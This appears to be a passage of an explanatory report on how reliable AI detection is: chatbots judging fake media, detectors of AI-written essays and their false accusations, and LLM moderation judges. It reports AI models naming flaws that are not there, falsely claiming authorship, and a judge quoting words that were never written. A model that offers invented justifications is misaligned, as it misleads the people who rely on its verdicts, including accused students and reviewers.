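Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then part of Google's newest generation, appears in seven of the 33 earlier entries. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when Gemini could presumably find the fact checks online.

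Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate for the trial or for any one chatbot, or compare the result with NewsGuard's. Thirty-three faulty entries would be a terrible result out of 40 claims but quite a good one out of 400. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 and ChatGPT in nine, which suggests that Grok did worse if every chatbot received every question.

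### Tests that include genuine images

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error by giving 36 detectors the same 100 images, 79 fakes and 21 authentic photographs. The researchers picked difficult fakes, such as selfies with only the face swapped and photos in which a phone's AI had edited one small area. Most of the images were small and heavily compressed. The detectors were seven general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots, five commercial detection services and 24 open-source classifiers.

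The table shows nine of the 36. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged (of 21) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 3 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 51.9% | 1 | 0.70 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35.4% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose | 35.4% | 0 | 0.79 |
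| DRCT | Open-source | 35.4% | 2 | 0.87 |
| Hive | Commercial | 30.4% | 0 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI's GPT | General-purpose | 22.8% | 2 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.2 | General-purpose | 89.9% | 21 | 0.47 |

The two best detectors are specialised commercial services, but the other three services caught no more fakes than Claude did. TruthScan and Claude missed the same number of fakes and raised the same number of false alarms. But TruthScan has a higher AUROC, so lowering its threshold would probably let it catch many more fakes with few extra false alarms. Someone who asks a chatbot "is this real?" gets a written answer and can't adjust the threshold.

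The false positive rates are very rough because there were so few genuine photos. A detector that flags none of the 21 could still have a false positive rate of up to about 13% over a larger set.

The general-purpose models in the table tended to call things real, except for GLM-5.2, which flagged every genuine photo as fake. In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in a larger test of 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake images. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, was right about 96.6% of the genuine images but only 34.5% of the fakes.

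Because of this lean, "fake" is a much more informative answer than "real". According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. If a quarter of the pictures sent to a fact-checker were fake, and detectors erred as often as they did on the 100 images, about 18% of the pictures that Claude Opus 4.8 called real would still be fake, compared with 25% of all the pictures sent. About 6% of the pictures that Reality Defender called real would be fake, but about a quarter of those it flagged as fake would be genuine.

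### Specialised detectors on material from social media

Specialised detectors often do far worse on new material than on the material their developers used. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from social media, mostly political deepfakes. Nine commercial tools were between 49% and 94% accurate on the images. Several companies advertised more than 98% accuracy, but four of the tools scored below 65%. A detector from a US government research programme missed 99% of the fake images and every fake video.

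About 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have been right that often. Only four commercial tools were more accurate than that on images, and none were on videos.

Results were similar on Deepfake-Eval-2024, another collection of fakes from the web. The best commercial detector reached 82% accuracy, and three fine-tuned open-source models reached 61% to 69%. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) then matched the commercial result by adapting standard image-recognition models, so the gap was probably not due to a secret technique.

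Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested whether AI models could detect fake videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies made with more recent generators. They took the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips and had nine video generators continue from it, as a propagandist might do with a real photograph. Seven trained classifiers had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on established test sets, but their averages fell to between 0.44 and 0.57 on the new clips, about as good as guessing. Ten general-purpose models were also unreliable, and their results varied with the wording of the prompt and the generator used.

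The researchers also simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. Multimodal models (which take images or video as well as text) fine-tuned to detect fake videos caught 46% of them before the simulated sharing and 1.4% after. A detection rate measured on original files is therefore a poor guide to how well a model detects fakes in the copies most people see.

Human reviewers were also unreliable, recognising 68.6% of the fake clips from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones. All five reviewers judged the same 633 fakes to be real. On a mix of these fakes and real clips, Gemini's accuracy averaged over the two groups was about 55%, and the trained classifiers were again no better than guessing. A chatbot's second opinion therefore adds little on the fakes that people find hardest to spot.

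All these results date from August 2026 or earlier. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better, but video generators are improving too.

### Whether the flaws that a model names exist

A chatbot that calls a picture fake usually points to flaws, such as a distorted hand or a shadow that falls the wrong way. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether such flaws were there. Human annotators marked which flaws from a fixed list appeared in each of a large set of deepfakes. The researchers then told each model that an image was fake and asked it to describe the flaws. In a separate task, the model had to decide whether an image was fake.

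| Model | Marked flaws that the model named | Named flaws that annotators had not marked | Accuracy at telling real from fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 65% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 62% | 62% |

More than half of the flaws each model named were ones that no annotator had marked, and nearly every answer contained at least one such flaw. Claude found the most real flaws, but its answers were about twice as long as the other models', which gave it more chances to name flaws that weren't there.

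These percentages probably overstate how much the models invent. Annotators can overlook a flaw, and telling a model that an image is fake encourages it to list flaws. A separate language model also matched each answer to the fixed list and may have made mistakes. Even so, a reader who took a model's list of flaws as evidence would be relying on many that annotators looking for flaws had not seen.

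Kuckreja and colleagues approached the same problem by scoring each explanation as a whole. Annotators drew boxes around the flaws in fake images and described them, and the researchers trained a model on this material to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings agreed closely with those of two human experts, though only on examples where the experts agreed with each other. The best model, an open one from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 3.59, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.17. SIDA, a detector built specifically to explain its verdicts, scored 2.32. The researchers found that existing systems often blamed lighting or colour when the real flaws were in shapes or physical plausibility.

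Specialised training can make hallucination worse. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) tested LEGION, another detector that explains its results, and found that it described at least one flaw in every image, including the real ones. It sometimes described hands that were not in the picture. Its developers had trained it only on fakes, so it had never seen images without flaws to report.

A chatbot can also cite a real flaw that did not affect its verdict. The NewsGuard test roughly illustrates this. When the Sora logo was visible, the chatbots usually cited it, and also mentioned distortions and unnatural lighting. When the logo was removed, they mostly failed to recognise the same videos as fake, although removing a logo is unlikely to repair the lighting. These flaws therefore probably had not decided the verdict. A user who read the first answer might wrongly conclude that the chatbot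 could recognise Sora videos by their lighting.

According to *EviDet* (2026), developers of earlier detectors that explain their verdicts did not explicitly test whether the predictions depended on the cues cited in the explanations. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) scored verdicts and explanations separately, and found that detectors that classified images well did not necessarily give explanations that matched the images. A detector's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its explanations belong in a case file.

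### Claims that a chatbot can look up

Chatbots did much better in an experiment that sounds similar. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or aligned actors had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, like "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, like "why did this happen?" They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

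An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

NPR also compared how often each tool failed to challenge a story at all. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and that the questions were not typical of normal use. Another weakness is that NPR used only false stories, just as the Sora test used only fake videos, so a chatbot that denied everything would have done very well.

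This test differed from the Sora test mainly in the evidence available outside the false story. The shelling of a monastery leaves news reports, official statements and other people's photographs, which a chatbot with web search can find and compare with the claim. A new video of an arrest that never happened may have no such evidence. Newspapers do not normally report that an event did not take place, so until a fact-checker publishes a check of the video, the chatbot has to judge it by how it looks or treat the lack of reports as a sign that it is fake.

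In the Full Fact trial, several chatbots accepted the fake picture of a Ryanair window as real before an article about it was published. Once they could find an article, all the chatbots got it right, presumably without having become any better at examining images.

Looking things up may also explain why GPT-5 did unusually well on political deepfakes. In the test by Lin and colleagues, it missed only 18% of the fake images, and its overall accuracy implies that it flagged almost none of the genuine ones. Its AUROC on videos was 0.85, higher than that of any commercial tool they tried. The images and videos had circulated publicly, and journalists or fact-checkers had already verified each one, so Lin and colleagues suggest that access to online information may have helped the paid models. The images may also have been easier than the 100 that OpenAI's model mostly misjudged.

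For *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 222 misleading videos, some by re-editing genuine footage and others by adding AI-generated faces, objects or scenes. They asked AI models to explain what was false in each video, and let them search the web for related videos to compare it with. GPT-5.5 identified 98.9% of the false points where editors had spliced in other footage to make an event look more or less serious, but between 11% and 17% for the three kinds of AI-generated change.

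Finding the original footage can show what an editor cut or moved, but the models often wrongly attributed AI-generated changes to ordinary splicing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers kept an AI-altered video only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both failed to detect the change visually. The test included no unaltered videos, so it cannot show how often a model would report manipulation where there was none.

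Search also brings in bad sources. One of the false stories was about an online petition in Taiwan calling for the president's resignation. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard reports that Copilot cited AmigoNews.net for the false figure. French government investigators had linked that site to a network of fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees.

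Meta AI made a different kind of error when it attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, but a pro-Russian network had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. The chatbot repeated a forged attribution, which looks like a hallucinated source but could also come from a model that never invented anything.

Reliable sources are scarcest just after an event, so a chatbot often has little to look up at a time when a faked video of the event may already be spreading. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which NPR cites, found that AI tools gave more inaccurate information when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were few. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports a similar finding by NewsGuard, that chatbots with web search had become more likely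 to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

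## Detecting AI-written text in universities and publishing

A chatbot can look up a public event, but there is usually no record it can check to find out who wrote an essay. Teachers and editors have to judge the text itself. Some have asked a chatbot whether it wrote the text, while others use classifiers that companies train to recognise AI writing. These methods differ greatly in how often they wrongly label human writing as AI-generated.

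### The Texas A&M University–Commerce case

In May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught agricultural sciences at Texas A&M University–Commerce, used ChatGPT to check whether his students had used it to write their final assignments. NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he tested each paper twice and told the students that the chatbot's output had identified every one as its own work. He said they would receive an "X" for the course.

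Texas A&M University-Commerce said some students temporarily received an "X", meaning "incomplete", while Mumm looked into their work. Nobody failed the class or was barred from graduating over the matter. Mumm later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

The result should have made him suspicious, because a test that flags every paper can't separate cheats from honest students. Testing each paper twice added little evidence, since a model can make the same mistake both times.

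If a professor asks ChatGPT whether it wrote a student's essay and it says yes, the answer is a hallucination even if it happens to be true, because the model has no record to check. Writing an essay doesn't change a model's parameters (the numbers set by training), and the model receives an essay pasted into a new conversation like any other text. The company may keep a log, and some chatbots keep notes on a user's earlier conversations, but a model answering a professor can't search the student's account.

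### Whether a model can recognise its own writing

A model might still recognise its own style in text it doesn't remember writing, but *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) explains why pretraining gives it no reason to learn this. During pretraining, a model predicts text it did not write, and its predictions never affect what it sees next. After further training, models do react to their own output within a conversation, and they can report that somebody has inserted words into their reply. But a professor who pastes in an essay gives the model no such conversation.

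In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. They then asked every model whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When the models had to pick the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts.

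The models differed mainly in how often they claimed to have written a text. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never did, while GLM claimed nearly half of the texts. In one case, GPT-5's stated reason was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". If Mumm had been able to use GPT-5, he would probably have cleared the whole class, including any students who had cheated.

Other researchers have found that models have some ability to recognize their own writing. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and found that the results depended heavily on how they posed the question. Models did better when they picked their own text from a pair than when they judged a single text, as they would have to if a professor gave them one essay. Accuracy on single texts was closer to chance.

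St. Amand and colleagues also found that models tend to identify whichever text they rate higher as their own. The models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Neither study included human writing, but if this tendency extends to student work, a chatbot would be most likely to identify the best essays as its own.

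A model's internal activations hold more information than its answers do. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' summaries of 8,192 news articles with summaries by people. A simple classifier using a model's internal activations could distinguish the two well, even when the summaries were very short. The researchers had to train the classifier, so their method is closer to a commercial detector than to asking a chatbot a question.

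### How a trained classifier turns text into an accusation

One signal that a classifier can use is how predictable the words are. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities over a whole text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

N is the number of words, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity, and a simple detector flags any text below some limit. Plain human writing is predictable too, so the detector can also flag text written by people.

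A classifier can also learn its own signals from paired examples. Its developer collects texts written by people, has language models write others on the same subjects and at the same lengths, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. Because subject and length match, the classifier has to rely on differences in wording and structure. The classifier still has no record of what any chatbot wrote. An investigator can put a plagiarized passage next to the original, but AI writing usually has no original to show. "There's no smoking gun," Emily Isaacs, an administrator at Montclair State University, told Newsday.

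Someone has to choose a threshold before acting on a detector's score. Lucy Collins, an ethics professor, describes doing so in *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized* (2026). She ran every final essay through Pangram, a commercial detector, and emailed each student whose essay it rated as at least 60% AI-generated. They could rewrite the essay or accept a C. She researched Pangram's accuracy only after several students protested that they had written their essays themselves. A score of 60% does not mark the boundary between honest and dishonest work, and it is not the probability that a student cheated.

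Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, abstains in a limited way by withholding exact scores between 1% and 19%, because low scores are more likely to mislead. The company also advises teachers not to discipline students based only on its detector's results, according to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026).

### Two tests of Pangram

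In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source detector, RoBERTa. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, novels, résumés, consumer reviews and restaurant reviews. The researchers matched verified human writing with text from four of the best models available at the time.

Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both essentially zero on medium and long passages, and slightly higher on short ones. Of the other two commercial detectors, which did less well, GPTZero was better at avoiding false positives and OriginalityAI was better at ranking AI text above human text. Jabarian and Imas judged RoBERTa unsuitable for high-stakes uses. Pangram also kept catching AI text after it had gone through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites text to evade detectors.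 GPTZero and OriginalityAI were vulnerable to StealthGPT.

They also propose a way to compare detectors that suits a university better than overall accuracy. The university sets a cap on the share of human texts it is willing to flag, such as 0.5%. It adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compares how much AI text each one catches. Pangram was the only detector that met the 0.5% cap while detecting AI text accurately. However, these thresholds can be relied on to meet the cap only for texts like those in the sample, which contained no student essays. A university could set its own threshold using essays that students wrote before ChatGPT existed.

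A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 were from 2013–2015, before chatbots could have helped, and 336 were from 2023–2025. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each abstract: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished with the full paper as context, and one written from scratch using only the paper. They then ran every version through a humanizer called Undetectable AI.

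They ran Pangram, GPTZero and, as a supplementary comparison, GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model. The table shows the results for the older abstracts.

| Detector | Human originals flagged | AI versions flagged | AI versions flagged after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 55.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.7% | 64.9% | 69.5% |

GPT-5 Nano, the general-purpose model, flagged nearly half of the abstracts known to be written by people, while the trained classifiers flagged none. With a sample of 306 abstracts, the classifiers' actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. The humanizer did not reduce GPT-5 Nano's detection rate, but the model is of little use as a detector because it produces so many false positives.

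These figures do not show that Pangram mistakes human writing for AI writing. The paper's title refers to two other problems, one of which is that the humanizer evaded both commercial detectors almost completely. StealthGPT did not do so in the earlier test of Pangram. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still meant the same thing, so some may have been unusable.

The other problem is editing. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts that Gemini had polished without seeing the paper, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For the recent abstracts, the figures were 80% and 49%. These are detection rates if a university forbids such editing, but very high false positive rates if it allows it. Karr and colleagues call this light editing, but they asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes further than correcting grammar. A student who used AI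 only to correct punctuation might be much less likely to be flagged.

Changing a detector's threshold barely helps. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of polished recent abstracts it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. Capping false positives works well for separating human text from AI text, but it can't make a detector distinguish permitted AI help from forbidden AI help.

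Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the recent abstracts in their published form, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI, so Karr and colleagues rightly don't call the flagged abstracts false positives. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. The researchers link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, but style alone explains them poorly, because neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013–2015.

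The most likely explanation is that many of the recent authors had used AI. However, Pangram flagged 9.6% of computer scientists' abstracts, and it would be surprising if theologians used AI nearly three times as often. Pangram was also more sensitive to AI polishing in theology, flagging 92% of polished recent abstracts, compared with 70% in computer science. Authors who used the same amount of AI could therefore face different risks of being flagged because of their subjects.

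### Why published error rates vary so much

Much of the case against detectors rests on old tests. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a 2023 evaluation in which all 14 tools were less than 80% accurate. Jabarian and Imas consider the earlier independent tests out of date because those tests covered older techniques. However, the University of Kentucky warns that a detector's performance can change within a semester as companies release new language models.

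Detectors are also less accurate on texts that combine human and AI writing. MercoPress describes a test from February 2026 on 192 texts, some of them mixed. Originality was 69% accurate and Turnitin 61%, and both performed poorly on the mixed texts. No single label fits an essay in which the student wrote three paragraphs and a chatbot wrote two, so accuracy on such texts depends partly on how the researchers label them.

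MercoPress also reports on a 90-study review published in *Discover Education* on 17 October 2026. The review found that some detectors misclassified human work and that results varied considerably between detectors. The news report gives no combined error rate, and it links to a company that sells a detector. A combined rate would be of limited use to a university, since it would average over different detectors, kinds of text and definitions of AI writing.

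In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed an order against Workado, a company that had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The type of text was central to the case. The FTC said that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and an FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

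The official notice, the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), describes the 53% more narrowly, as accuracy on non-academic text generated by AI. By that description, the figure is a detection rate, so comparing it with a coin toss would also require knowing how often the detector flagged human text. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was trained or tuned only for academic writing, while its customers submitted marketing material. The case is therefore poor evidence about student essays, but as with the image detectors, the advertised accuracy did not carry over to new material. The final order, which the FTC later approved by three votes to none, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

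### Unequal errors across groups of writers

In the best-known study of bias, Stanford researchers tested detectors in 2023 on essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of these essays as AI-written but were nearly perfect on essays by native speakers. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) gives the usual explanation that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, and detectors treat predictability as a sign of AI.

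Later evidence is mixed. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that false positive rates vary widely and are highest for students who learned English later. It also mentions a test in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. That sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of nearly 2%, but it does rule out a rate near 61%, at least for that detector and those students.

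A much larger study, which MercoPress dates to October 2026, compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing. Editing raised the AI scores on some of the 13 detection systems and lowered them on others. Unpolished English therefore does not always raise the score, and any bias against non-native writers probably depends on the detector. A university would have to measure that bias for the detector it uses.

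Karr and colleagues did not compare native and non-native writers, so their result of zero false positives does not settle whether Pangram or GPTZero is biased against non-native writers. Their results on editing suggest another possible source of bias. Non-native students may use AI to translate a sentence or make it clearer, and some universities allow this. A detector that never flagged text written without AI could still flag these students more often than classmates who needed no help.

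Some research suggests that detectors also unfairly flag autistic writers, but Summer Chambers, a linguistics doctoral student who has examined the question, told Newsday that it needs more study.

### A university with 10,000 essays

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays and AI wrote 900 of them entirely. That 9% share comes from a large study in *Science*. Kumar (2026) cites the study in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* and notes that its data are from spring 2024 and the true figure may now be higher. Suppose also that the detector catches 873 of the 900, or 97%, which is roughly the rate at which Pangram caught the abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch.

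The table shows how the result changes with the false positive rate and with what students do. Precision is calculated as before.

| Situation | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 0.5% | 873 | about 46 | 95% |
| False positive rate of 1% | 873 | 91 | 91% |
| False positive rate of 9% | 873 | 819 | 52% |
| 0.5%, and half of the 900 cheats use a humanizer | about 450 | about 46 | 91% |
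| 0.5%, and 2,000 honest students polish their essays with AI | 873 | about 1,320 | 40% |

The 0.5% rate is Jabarian and Imas' strict cap, and 1% is roughly the rate Turnitin states for its own detector. The 9% rate comes from a detector that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to The Young Reporter, a student publication in Hong Kong. The fourth row assumes that about 3% of humanized essays still trigger a flag.

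In the last row, the university allows AI polishing, and the detector flags 64% of the polished essays, as Pangram did with the older abstracts. Those essays produce about 1,280 of the 1,320 false alarms. If the university banned polishing, those flags would be correct and precision would rise to about 98%. In this example, the university's rule about editing affects precision more than the choice between a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate and one with 9%.

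Even a low false positive rate adds up over a degree. At a rate of 0.5%, a student who submits 40 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a person's style changes slowly. In that case, fewer honest students would be accused, but those students would be accused repeatedly, and a second or third flag would look like confirmation that they had cheated.

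Washington State University made a similar calculation before cancelling its detection contract in February 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that the university's detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and that a university memo estimated that a 1% false positive rate would mean almost 1,500 wrong flags. This estimate is slightly too high, because the rate applies only to assignments that students wrote themselves. The memo also records that, between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence.

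### Accusations against students and authors

Students accused of using AI have to prove that they did the work alone, which is difficult afterwards. A professor at the University of Houston-Downtown gave Leigh Burrell a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her grade because he believed AI had written it. Some students now record their screens for hours while they do homework, according to The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025).

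One such dispute went to court in New York. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay that reportedly received a Turnitin score of 100%. The university's report on the violation did not detail how the detector had reached that score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newby said his only help had come from a tutor in a university programme for autistic students.

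In January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber called Adelphi University's finding of AI plagiarism against student Orion Newby "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, Newsday reported. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* says the court found that he did not use AI. The law firm Steptoe gives a narrower account, in which the university lost because it had failed to consider Newby's evidence. On that account, the ruling sets no standard for detector accuracy, but a university can't treat a detector's score as conclusive.

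In publishing, recent disputes have mostly been about how much AI help is acceptable. *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?* (Palmer, 2026) describes two cases that began with a detector. In August 2026, a student newspaper used Pangram to check an opinion piece by Zvezdelina Stankova, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, and the detector rated it as 33% AI-generated. Stankova said she had used AI only to help edit it. In October, Santiago Schnell resigned as provost of Dartmouth College after a detector flagged some of his published writing. He admitted using a language model to help write, but said it had not replaced his research or judgement.

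Both authors acknowledged using AI, so the detector correctly found that AI had been involved. It could not determine whether the ideas and the work were each author's own, which was what readers were arguing about. Palmer notes that academics have not agreed on the limits of acceptable help.

### Universities that turned detectors off

Abandoning AI detectors had become a trend among American universities by October 2026, according to Chopra's AFP article *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, and Yale has also disabled it. According to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), UCLA and UC San Diego stopped using AI detection in 2024, the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. HEPI wants British universities to do the same and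 to rely more on staged submissions and oral examinations.

Nine South African universities described their policies to Mashabane (2026) for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*. Some had dropped detectors, one had never used them, and many said a detector's result could not be conclusive evidence of misconduct. A Boise State University committee went further in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), finding no justification for adopting detectors or for using their results as evidence at all.

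Karr and colleagues would still allow a detector's score as one part of a wider review that includes drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation. Such evidence isn't foolproof either. Kumar describes a student who sent him a chat log as proof of having written a first draft, but the conversation in the log had started only after Kumar confronted the student.

Other colleges are moving in the opposite direction. Sharkey (2026), in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, reports from her own experience that colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the software students use to submit their work. Pangram can then scan every submission automatically, including essays no teacher had reason to suspect. This lowers the base rate of AI-written text among the scanned essays, and therefore the detector's precision.

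## Language models that judge harmful content and give reasons

Adelphi University's report on Orion Newby did not detail how the detector had reached its score, so he had little to argue against. A language-model judge gives reasons for its verdict. Social media platforms and AI companies can use such judges to decide whether posts, messages and chatbot answers break a written policy. If the reasons are true, they could help anyone who wants to check or contest a verdict.

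### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a content classification model that anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer gives the model a written policy and the content to classify. The model outputs its reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, and then a decision on whether the content breaks the policy. The developer can read both. The policy can cover almost anything, such as video game forum posts about cheating or fake reviews on a shopping site.

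Developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples that they have labeled using the policy. The classifier is never given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. If the company changes the rule, it has to retrain the classifier, whereas with a language model judge it only has to edit the policy text.

The model is a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. As described, this reward depends on the verdict, so Safety Reasoner could receive it even when its reasons were poor.

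Judges are also slow and use a lot of computing power. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the computing power in some of the company's launches.

### Accuracy at judging and at recalling facts

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for both sizes of the judge. In the hardest test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as right only if it matched the correct label for every policy. The other two tests used OpenAI's 2022 moderation examples and ToxicChat, a public set of questions to a chatbot. Their results are F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate:

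F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The last column of the table shows how often the models gave wrong answers without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1 on 2022 examples | F1 on ToxicChat | Wrong on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% | 89.6% |
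| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b (general-purpose) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (general-purpose) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% | – |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% | – |

A score of 46.3% is better than it sounds, because the judge must be right about all five policies. If its errors were independent, a judge that was right about each policy 86% of the time would be right about all five only about 47% of the time.

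The larger judge got 82% of the factual questions wrong, slightly more than the general-purpose model that OpenAI made it from, but it was 14 points better at applying several policies at once. This is strong evidence that a model's hallucination rate on recall questions does not show how well it can moderate.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no figures. Trained classifiers can also fail badly on unfamiliar material. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists an F1 of 79.0% for OpenAI's older Moderation classifier on OpenAI's own examples, but only 25.4% on ToxicChat. Part of that drop may come from differences in what the two datasets count as harmful.

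OpenAI also warns that the judge's chain of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the judge was asked to interpret. The company chose not to train the reasoning directly because it wants developers to see how the model reaches a decision. OpenAI does not report how often the reasoning contains hallucinations.

### A correct verdict with an invented quotation

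Suppose a forum suspends members for a week if they threaten someone. If the threat mentions a weapon, the forum bans them permanently and informs the police. A member posts, "Dana, I know which bus you take home. You'll be sorry on Thursday." The judge correctly rules that the post is a threat, but its rationale quotes the member as writing "I'll bring my knife", and the post does not mention a knife.

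A reviewer who reads only the rationale may ban the member and send the police a false report. The case would still count as a success in the forum's accuracy figures, because the verdict was right.

The member could then appeal and truthfully say that they never mentioned a knife. If the reviewer sees only the case file, the denial will look like a lie. If the reviewer also sees the post, they may cancel the whole penalty because the recorded reason is false, even though the member did threaten Dana.

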